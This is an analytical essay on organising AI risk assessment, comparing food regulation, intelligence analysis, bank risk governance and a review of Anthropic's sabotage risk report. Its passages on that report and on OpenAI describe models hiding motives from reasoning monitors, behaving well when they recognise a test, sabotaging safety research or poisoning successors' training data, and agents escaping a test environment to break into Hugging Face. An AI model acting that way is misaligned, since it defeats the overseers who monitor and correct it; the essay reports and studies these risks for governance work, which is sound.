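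The committee thought that the main trouble with risk assessment was incomplete science, which reorganisation cannot fix. Where data are lacking, assessors have to make judgement calls whether or not they are separate from regulators. Separation would also hinder the discussions with assessors that regulators need in order to interpret an estimate. AI evaluators face the same problem when they decide how many attempts to give a model and whether a near miss counts as a success. Separating them from the people who reduce the risk would not make those choices any less debatable.

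The committee proposed procedural safeguards instead. As D. Warner North recounted in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), it wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions, have outside scientists review them, and follow uniform guidelines. The US Environmental Protection Agency credits the Red Book with principles that the agency still uses. An earlier document on the cancer risks of pesticides had already recommended analysing health data independently of the economic impact.

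The European Union moved food risk assessment and risk management into separate institutions. Wageningen University & Research's *European Union level* traces the change to the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. Under the earlier system, a scientific committee already assessed risks and the European Commission managed them, according to *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) then created the European Food Safety Authority, or EFSA. EFSA gives scientific advice, while the Commission, national authorities and the European Parliament make policy and authorise products, according to Food Safety News' *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014). An EU document on EU Monitor calls this split the "single biggest innovation" in the food law. British analysts similarly set the country's terrorism threat level and leave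 the response to others.

Even the best-known example of institutional separation includes a legal duty to cooperate. The chapter that governs EFSA, titled *European Food Safety Authority*, requires the agency, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that risk assessment, management and communication fit together.

Separation did not end public distrust either. Campaigners who gathered a large petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate also objected to EFSA's evidence. Companies seeking approval for a pesticide supply many of the studies that EFSA assesses. In reply to the petition, the Commission promised a proposal on the transparency of assessments and the quality and independence of the underlying studies. An independent AI evaluator has the same weakness if the developer supplies the model, the logs and the only description of the training.

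Meanwhile, American advisers had started to worry that the separation had gone too far, because some agencies had treated the Red Book's distinction as a reason to keep assessors away from the officials who would use their work. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later National Research Council committee argued that an assessment should start from the decision it will inform, and that assessors should work with officials and the people affected to decide which questions to answer, since a scientifically sound assessment can still address the wrong ones.

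*Science and Decisions* (2009), from another committee of the same council, turned this advice into a procedure. Officials and assessors first agree on which options are available, and the assessment then compares them. Officials may not influence the result. An AI executive, for example, might be choosing between releasing a model to fifty vetted security firms and releasing it to everyone. She could not learn how much riskier the wider release is from even a very precise measurement of what the model can do with every safeguard switched off. If the evaluators had known about the choice, they could have tested both options.

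### Kent's dilemma

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became a senior CIA analyst, described the same problem in intelligence work in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Analysts who work too closely with policymakers may lose their independence and tell them what they want to hear, but if they keep too far away, they get no guidance and policymakers ignore them. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* describes Kent's book as probably the most influential one on US intelligence analysis.

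Kent thought that too much distance between analysts and policymakers did more harm than too little. In lecture notes from the 1970s, he argued that warnings often failed because the people who gave them and the people who received them had different priorities and mindsets. Yet readers tend to remember him for warning against getting too close. Gary Schmitt traces the American belief that good analysis requires distance from policy back to Kent's book, and *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, describes his model as a strict separation. Colleagues from his years at the CIA also remembered him cautioning analysts against being seduced by powerful policymakers. Perhaps he worried most about whichever danger was more immediate at the time.

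His point about warnings applies to AI developers, whose evaluators mostly produce warnings. An evaluator might report that a model scored 65% on a set of hacking tasks. An executive who doesn't know what a normal score is, or which running jobs the finding affects, can't decide how to respond. To write a more useful warning, the evaluator has to know a lot about the executive's choices, and learning about them brings her closer to the pressures that Kent feared.

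### What evaluators and safeguard builders need from each other

OpenAI conceptually separates assessing a risk from reducing it by reporting on capabilities first and safeguards second. This order suits misuse by people, because evaluators can test the model without its filter and don't need to know anything about the filter.

Separating assessment from mitigation suits sabotage less well. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025), who worked on the company's pilot report, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team was interested in making three largely independent arguments: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend any, and the company would catch it if it tried. The capability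 argument was weak by itself, because without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The team had to combine dozens of smaller claims about the model and its surroundings, so its risk estimate depended on the safeguards from the start.

Safeguard builders need the threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and by which steps. While tracing nine possible routes to catastrophe, Bowman's team found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the routes. An engineer with a hundred permissions to tidy up has no reason to start with that one unless an assessor tells her about the routes.

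Evaluators and engineers should therefore share most of what they know, but the evaluators should keep their test questions to themselves. If engineers adjust a filter or a model until it does well on those questions, a good score is no longer strong evidence that the risk has fallen. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Opus 4 by not training the model directly against the automated monitoring systems it used to look for misbehaviour.

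### One report and two reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is also the best-documented example of a middle arrangement, in which one team writes the assessment and others with more distance check it. Four people wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it internally for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had access to all the same information. METR reviewed it from outside and, according to Bowman, had no financial relationship with the company. The work took about six months, mostly because the team had to ask hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond.

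The writers also considered mitigation, listing possible new protections with rough estimates of their value. For example, they thought that automated monitoring of most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also stop the model. To keep this from blurring the assessment, they focused on the situation on 20 August 2025. Later revisions clarified that situation and did not add safeguards. This rule prevents writers from answering a reviewer by promising a fix and then counting it as if it were already working.

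The writers concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and both reviews supported that conclusion. Bowman said the internal reviewers disagreed with some of the framing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains more detailed objections.

METR's main objection was to the writers' argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that a dangerous motive would therefore probably show up in what it wrote. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task, because training could have taught the model to leave such motives out by habit, without any written plan to do so.

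If that is possible, the company's alignment tests also become less reliable. A model might recognise a test and behave well without writing that it had noticed, and METR thought the report was too confident in ruling this out. METR's other significant objection concerned two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. The report did not explain the basis for its judgement of how difficult these acts would be, and that difficulty probably depends on Anthropic's precautions. METR, as an assessor, was therefore asking for information about safeguards that a strict separation would withhold.

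METR also made two smaller criticisms. The writers had taken the fact that Opus 4 was easily tricked into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR considered this barely any evidence. The writers had also been reassured by exercises in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that this misbehaviour was common and easy to trigger, so the exercises provided little evidence about rare or subtle misbehaviour.

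An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The drop understates how many issues were addressed, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation. It also doesn't measure how much the report improved. The writers did not accept every remaining concern, and they published without waiting for agreement, though they thought more time might have settled some of the disputes.

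The most important correction was about training. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether training had rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and monitors that read its reasoning then miss them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. The company revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications". It had already started to avoid this kind of pressure in newer models, and said the work with METR sped up some of the changes.

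This episode supports keeping assessors at a distance. According to Anthropic, its mistake about its own training became clear only when METR, an outsider, asked for details about something insiders thought they already knew. The internal reviewers had full access but apparently had not exposed the mistake. The usual argument for distance is that insiders may shade an estimate to protect a launch, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone did so here. One case can't establish that outside reviewers are generally better at finding such mistakes, but it does suggest that a second team in the same company can share the first team's false beliefs.

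The correction depended on Anthropic investigating honestly and reporting an answer that weakened its own case, so *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is too generous when it greets the correction with "The system works!" METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By publication it had interviewed one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, although it made no changes. METR has said that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

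The reviewers also reached their agreement when no launch depended on the result. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in late October, having already decided that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a document. The Red Book committee wanted the written assessment and the outside review to come before the decision, when an objection can still change it. A review after release can improve the next report and the next model's training, as this one did, but it cannot show how either side would behave with a launch at stake.

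The next review was faster but still came after the launch. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with its *Sabotage Risk Report* due shortly afterwards. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one dated 3 March. According to METR, Anthropic again shared the redacted passages and a draft of the internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed how well the company's alignment assessment could detect problems, which was also one of its main doubts in 2025.

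Outside review was still not automatic when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so.

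## Does a developer need one central risk function?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The dispute raises the question of whether a developer needs a central risk function, a unit that coordinates all the company's risk work, or can leave each risk to specialists in the teams that build the models.

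### What OpenAI changed

The newspaper's and OpenAI's accounts agree on most of the facts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first relayed the newspaper's report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's reply the next day. In it, a spokesperson listed research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". This fits the newspaper's description of specialists inside existing teams, which Constantin treats as undisputed, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

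The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether these people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February and led the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. In its denial, which also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI did not say who leads the team now, whether its members still work together, or who compares biological risks with cyber risks. Both accounts could be roughly right if the team kept its name but its members now work separately.

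OpenAI's motives are also open to interpretation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that the company described the change as streamlining before it goes public, and chief executive Sam Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests". OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which worked on longer-term risks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff also left around then, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

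This history justifies some suspicion, but it doesn't show that the new arrangement will miss more risks than the old one. By both accounts, the Preparedness team still existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

An undisputed change earlier in July may matter more. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would hold the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Jain reports to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Whether or not OpenAI has a Preparedness team, its risk analysts now work under an executive who is also responsible for research.

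### The case for embedding analysts

Chen's memo makes a good argument for the change. OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A separate team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except approve it or ask for a delay. An analyst who works with the researchers while they design a training environment can ask them to close a network connection before anyone depends on it.

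The subjects also have little in common. A biologist who judges whether a model could help someone grow a virus would be no use in judging a browser attack, and putting her on a team with a hacker wouldn't make either better at their job. Both probably learn more from daily contact with the people who know the model.

Embedded analysts also hear things that nobody would put in a report. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites one criticism of risk management in other industries, that supervisors may not realise they see only what the people they supervise choose to show them. It is harder for a team to withhold information from an analyst who attends its meetings.

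The drawback is that an analyst inside the team also shares its deadlines and loyalties. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned, described a culture of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. During a sprint, an analyst has little time for a question that isn't on the schedule, and raising it may annoy colleagues she is friendly with.

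### The case for one team

The best reason for a central team is that some harms come from a combination of problems that different specialists assess. The Hugging Face break-in required a model that was good at hacking, a test environment with a way out, and a monitoring system that did not cover the model. A cyber specialist could have measured the hacking skill and a security engineer could have examined the test environment, and each might reasonably have reported a manageable problem. Together, these problems caused the damage. A model that is good at both hacking and AI research raises a similar worry, because it might tamper with the training of its successor. If the leads for the two subjects each conclude that the model is safe by their own threshold, it's possible that nobody has looked at both skills together.

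Other risks don't belong to any subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and that their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as biological weapons and hacking. If a company also divides its analysts by these categories, no one is clearly responsible for a new danger, and a biology lead who is already busy would be right to say that it isn't her job.

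A central team can also apply one standard across risk categories. At OpenAI, "High" is supposed to indicate a comparable level of danger in every category, so someone has to check that the biology and cyber specialists use it the same way. Someone also has to decide whether the next month of expert time goes to biological or cyber risk, since the leads will each sincerely argue for their own subject.

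OpenAI could answer that Jain sees every subject and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports from all of them. Both help, but Jain runs a large organisation and the advisory group mainly judges the reports it receives, so neither is well placed to notice when a needed report was never written. Combining the findings needs to be some people's job, and they need enough time to do it.

A developer could embed nearly all of its analysts and keep a small central team to maintain the list of risks, compare standards and study combinations. This would preserve most of the benefits of embedding, and it seems the best arrangement for a company that releases a model every few months. The central team would be politically vulnerable, though, because it would launch nothing and mostly ask other teams for information. A chief executive who wanted fewer side projects could easily cut it.

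### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies follow the three lines model, which divides these jobs among risk owners, challengers and internal auditors. Its origins are unclear, but banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions probably date from 2003. The model became far more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started recommending it.

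By 2015, 75% of the internal auditors in a worldwide survey of 14,518 said their organisation followed the model, although the survey left out people who had never heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model by 2023, and described how they could adopt it.

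| Line | Who, at an AI company | Job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product managers, up to the chief scientific or chief technology officer | Own the risk: identify, estimate and reduce it | Chief executive |
| Second | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff | Give expert help; monitor and challenge the owners | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
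| Third | Internal audit team under a chief audit executive | Check independently whether the owners and the challengers are doing their jobs | Board's audit committee |

In this scheme, the people who build a model carry most of the responsibility for its risks. A research lead has to make the first assessment of her own project's dangers and protect against them, and the risk management team helps her and questions her conclusions. This differs from the separations in the previous section, which were meant to keep the assessor away from the builder.

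Schuett prefers to make a single executive responsible for the risks of research or product development, because splitting the responsibility can dilute it. He also recommends against giving the challenge role to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A legal team is in the second line if it only advises the risk owners by writing opinions, but in the first line if it has to ensure that the company obeys the law, because it then owns part of the risk.

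When Schuett wrote, medium-sized AI laboratories usually had no risk management team, and he named OpenAI's new Preparedness team as a notable exception. That team was never purely a risk management team, because it also designed ways to contain risks and so owned part of them. Still, if specialists inside existing teams have taken over its work, OpenAI may have strengthened its risk owners while weakening the people who challenge them. The July change also suggests that the challengers have been weakened, because under the three lines model they should reach the chief executive and the board without going through a research executive.

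### Objections, and what happened in the banks

Many people who know the model well dislike it. Some object that extra layers duplicate work and slow everything down. At an AI company, an evaluator might run a hacking test, the risk team might ask for it again with different settings, and an auditor might then interview both of them about it. This is a real drawback, particularly when few people are qualified to do any of the three jobs. But some duplication is worthwhile, because a second test can catch a mistake in the first. Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

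A more serious objection is that the layers blur responsibility. Researchers may take more risks because a risk team will check their work, while the risk team assumes that the researchers, who know the model best, would have spoken up. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on this problem, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He replies that companies already have gaps because nobody has assigned the work clearly, and that having to write down who does what should expose some of them. This reply is convincing if the company names individuals, but much less so if it assigns all three layers to "the safety organisation".

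Banks provide the uncomfortable example. Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the crisis of 2007–2008, although banks had risk departments and auditors, and some version of the model had existed for years. Critics of the model describe four weaknesses:

- Traders and their managers earned more by taking risks than by avoiding them.
- Risk staff worked too close to the people making the profits and picked up their attitudes.
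- Many risk staff lacked the expertise to challenge what they saw.
- Internal audit was only as good as the individual auditors.

All four could easily apply to an AI developer. The shortage of expertise may be worse there, because the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who trained it. A board that sees three lines on a chart may also ask fewer questions than one that knows it has no protection.

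Schuett accepts the criticisms but thinks the answer is a better version of the model. He points out that banks may have implemented it badly and that practitioners have improved it since. He may be right, but defenders of the model could excuse any failure this way, so they should be able to describe in advance what a good implementation looks like. For example, it might include a chief risk officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss without the board's consent. Another option is to add layers. Critics have proposed a fourth line made up of regulators and external auditors, and a five-part version also exists, but more layers would presumably blur responsibility further.

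### What studies of companies show

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The closest was a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, which found that those following the practices of the first two lines more closely had better financial results. For internal audit alone, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is a weak measure, because managers who had just been through an audit would want to believe it helped.

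Research on banks offers more direct evidence about a central risk function. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better results and smaller falls in their share price on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

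In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good corporate governance mostly did not predict better performance, and some were associated with worse performance. These results fit the idea that who reports to whom matters more than the general quality of the board.

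Both studies support having a strong central function, but they are weak evidence about AI developers. The banks chose their own arrangements. A cautious bank is more likely both to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad loans, so the officer's apparent effect may come from caution the bank already had. An AI company that appointed a similar officer but was less cautious might gain little.

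The outcomes differ too. Banks lose money every day, so researchers can measure their losses and risk officers can learn from them, but the worst AI risks have little or no history. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid also measured returns to shareholders, whereas most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. A developer could therefore earn high returns for its shareholders for years while exposing everyone else to a growing danger.

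### Twelve developers on paper

Stelling and colleagues measured how much of this structure AI developers have promised. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can see exactly where it disagrees. Some of them also co-wrote the proposal by Campos and colleagues that supplied the criteria, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow one group's idea of good practice.

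The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic had the highest score, 49%, followed by G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Cohere had the lowest, 7%. A company that combined the best commitments of all twelve would score 75%. The gap between that combined score and the median was wider for governance than for any other area, perhaps because adopting a committee structure from another industry is much easier than inventing a test for a new danger.

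| What the company promises | Best score | What the others scored |
|---|---|---|
| A central function coordinating all risk work | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10%, the remaining nine 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three companies 25%, eight 0% |
| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the remaining nine 0% |
| A function that challenges management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies 10% or less |
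| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |

OpenAI scored 0% for a central risk function even though its Preparedness team existed at the time. According to Stelling and colleagues, a central function must coordinate all of a company's risk management, which OpenAI had not promised in its framework. If OpenAI did disband the team in July 2026, it lost its most visible group of catastrophic-risk specialists but not a complete central function, because it had never had one on paper.

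Anthropic's score also needs careful interpretation, because the assessors could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owns the company's risks or challenges the people who do. His power to approve decisions makes him an owner, but he also oversees the policy, which is closer to a challenger's work. Because he does both, it is less clear who would challenge him.

The scores cover written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. The scores also predate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A new assessment might give higher scores on some criteria, although neither company has announced a central function of the kind Stelling and colleagues looked for.

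### What an internal auditor would do

Internal audit is the part of the three lines model that AI companies lack most completely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices involved in creating one. Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board, and in principle they can see everything. Existing outside checks are narrower. METR and similar organisations test particular capabilities or review particular arguments, and security certificates cover information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer's governance works as a whole or whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

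The company first has to choose what the auditors examine. They could audit the model itself, for instance by checking whether a test for dangerous capabilities was valid. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce experts and can delay a release, and the findings go out of date as soon as someone discovers a new way to trick the model. Or they could audit the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response, which change more slowly. The cheapest option is to audit governance, which means checking who may decide what and whether staff escalate problems when the rules require it.

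Governance is the best thing to audit first. An auditor at OpenAI could find out in a few days whether the pause of 7 August went through the Safety Advisory Group, whether anyone objected, and whether staff respected the 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm. This work requires no hacking skills. Gomez and colleagues conclude that combining all three types of audit gives the most durable assurance, since one audit may catch a problem that another misses, but it also costs the most.

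For staffing, they favour a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company runs the programme and brings in outside specialists when needed. The company can then let its own auditors see its most sensitive files and give outsiders only what a particular audit requires. However, employees may hesitate to criticise their employer. A fully outsourced team would be more independent, but it would know less and create more opportunities for leaks. The company can reduce the risk of leaks by giving auditors access for a fixed time or by having them read files in a secure room.

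Annual audits, which are usual elsewhere, would quickly fall out of date. Major models have come out roughly every 110 days, so the company might replace the model, the safeguards and some of the managers between audits. Governance rules change less often than models, so the company can audit them less frequently and do quick reviews only for big changes, such as a new reporting line for the safety teams.

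When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it completed only one of its planned employee interviews before publication. An internal auditor could have done the rest without negotiating for access. But critics of internal audit in other industries say that auditors often intervene too late and side with the managers they should be checking. Having auditors report to the board helps only if the board reads their reports and sometimes acts on them.

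### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the three lines model. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define and assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing the most serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the process works. Results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company may still choose how to organise the assurance, whether by hiring auditors or using an outside firm.

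The code also describes an allocation of responsibilities that it presumes to be adequate, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. Glaese's post combines research and safety, so she would be a poor choice. Jain might qualify, but she reports to Glaese, and the rule is meant to give the monitoring job to someone without a stake in the research. OpenAI may have assigned the role to someone else, and a company can also comply with the code in another way. Even so, the July reorganisation does not fit the code well.

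California's SB 53 leaves companies more freedom. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal deployment, and how they govern that process, but it does not require a chief risk officer, a central team or an internal auditor. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The fine makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the next version of the framework vague. A developer that had promised a central risk team might have to defend itself to the state if it later divided the team up. Promising only "appropriate governance" would leave it free to reorganise.

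## Should risk analysts be able to block a decision?

Most risk analysts at AI companies can argue against a launch but cannot stop it. Giving them more power would correct for executives who care too little about harm to people outside the company, but the analysts' own mistakes would also have more effect on decisions. Companies can choose among four levels of authority.

| Grade | What it means | Where developers use it |
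|---|---|---|
| Advice | The decider hears the analysts' view and may ignore it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; reviewers at Microsoft and Meta |
| Advice that the decider must answer in writing | The decider may go ahead, but first has to record why the objection is wrong or outweighed | No clear example; OpenAI's written case for accepting a model's risks comes closest |
| Temporary hold | Analysts may stop an activity for a fixed time, or until a stated test is complete | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts, in part |
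| Veto | The activity cannot go ahead until the holder of the veto agrees | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; Google DeepMind's councils, for response plans; the safety committee of OpenAI's board |

An executive who must answer analysts' objections in writing can't simply ignore them. If the harm they warned about occurs, investigators can read what the executive knew and why she went ahead. A temporary hold on a decision needs an end date or a test for lifting it, because a hold that analysts can renew at will is a veto.

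The vetoes in the table belong to a senior officer, councils and a board committee. None clearly belongs to the people who run the tests. xAI has not published enough to be placed on the scale.

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power, though descriptions of it vary. Under rules from December 2023, the board could withhold a model that executives had judged safe, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*. The Decoder reported that after a later restructuring, the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's new corporate structure in return for several commitments. One lets the committee halt a release even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review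 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Another requires directors of the for-profit company to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.

A few days later, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described its power more modestly, telling O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, although he may have been speaking loosely. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy non-profit, was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Staff matter because four part-time directors can only object to problems that somebody has pointed out to them.

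*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rules, is more pessimistic. Its author expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group, the committee or the board would object, or that their objections would succeed.

### When a veto helps and when it hurts

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A delay would let engineers remove the danger but would cost $60 million in lost sales and idle staff. The expected harm is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so the company should wait.

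But outsiders would bear half of the harm, and the executive counts only the company's half. She compares $50 million with $60 million and releases the model. She hasn't misjudged the risk, so better advice won't change her decision, even proof that the risk really is 2%. To prevent the release, either someone else needs the power to stop her, or the law has to make the company pay for the other half.

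An analyst with a veto would stop the release and save an expected $40 million. But if her managers blame her for every harm she misses and never for a needless delay, she will block any release whose risk she can't rule out. If the next model had only a 0.2% chance of causing the same harm, her veto would cost $60 million to prevent an expected $10 million in harm.

The break-even risk in this example is 1.2%, because 1.2% of $5 billion is $60 million. An executive who counts only half the harm will wait only if the risk is at least 2.4%. The veto therefore helps only when the risk is between 1.2% and 2.4%. Above that range the executive would have waited anyway, and below it the analyst blocks models that the company should release. If the analyst vetoed one model with a 2% risk and nine with a 0.2% risk, the company would gain $40 million on the first and lose $50 million on each of the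 other nine.

The veto looks much better if the executive ignores more of the harm. If she counts only a tenth of it, she will release anything with a risk below 12%. At a risk of 11%, the expected harm is $550 million, so a veto would gain $490 million. Catastrophic risks are probably closer to this case, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and few companies could pay for the kind of harm that OpenAI's framework calls severe.

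A short hold can provide much of the benefit at a lower cost. Suppose two weeks of tests would cost $10 million and reliably show whether this model is dangerous. Even the executive who counts half the harm would agree to the tests, since $10 million is much less than $50 million. An analyst who worries too much would waste $10 million per false alarm instead of $60 million. But the hold is useful only if two weeks of testing can settle the question, which is plausible for hacking skill but doubtful for hidden motives.

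The critique of OpenAI's rules suggests a way to avoid some of these fights. It says that OpenAI has rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a launch. A company that isn't going to delay would do better to test earlier and add a safety buffer, a cautious allowance for what better testing might have found. The analysts would then warn of a risk at a lower score, while the launch date is still easy to move.

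The case for letting risk analysts veto a decision is strongest when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders and nobody could undo it, as with publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The case is much weaker when the company can reverse the decision in a day, or when delay is itself harmful. For example, a hospital waiting for a model that can find flaws in its network is less safe for every week that analysts hold the model back.

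### Two space shuttles

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures came most often from the leaders who received the analysis, and less often from the analysts or the people who gathered the information. If AI companies are similar, better tests will help them less than they hope.

Betts thought that reorganising intelligence agencies would bring modest gains at best, and he did not conclude that analysts should have more power. The evidence before a disaster is usually ambiguous, he argued, and leaders interpret it to fit what they already believe. A system sensitive enough to catch every threat would also produce so many false alarms that leaders would stop listening. Similarly, if risk analysts at an AI developer repeatedly block harmless models, their colleagues may not believe them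 when a model is dangerous.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger seems to fit his argument well. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold forecast for the next morning. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers attacked the evidence, but one of them said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, which in effect gave the company a veto.

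Thiokol's managers asked for a break to privately discuss the company's objection to launching Challenger. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known of Thiokol's original objection.

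The contractor's engineers had warned of the danger, but the veto belonged to their managers, who also wanted to please NASA, their customer. Moving the veto from NASA to the contractor did little good when those managers could give it up without the engineers' consent. AI companies should take this seriously when they give blocking power to "the safety organisation" but let its head withdraw an objection that the evaluators still hold.

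The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight but also on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers couldn't say how much the risk rose as the temperature fell. The sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which required numbers the engineers did not have.

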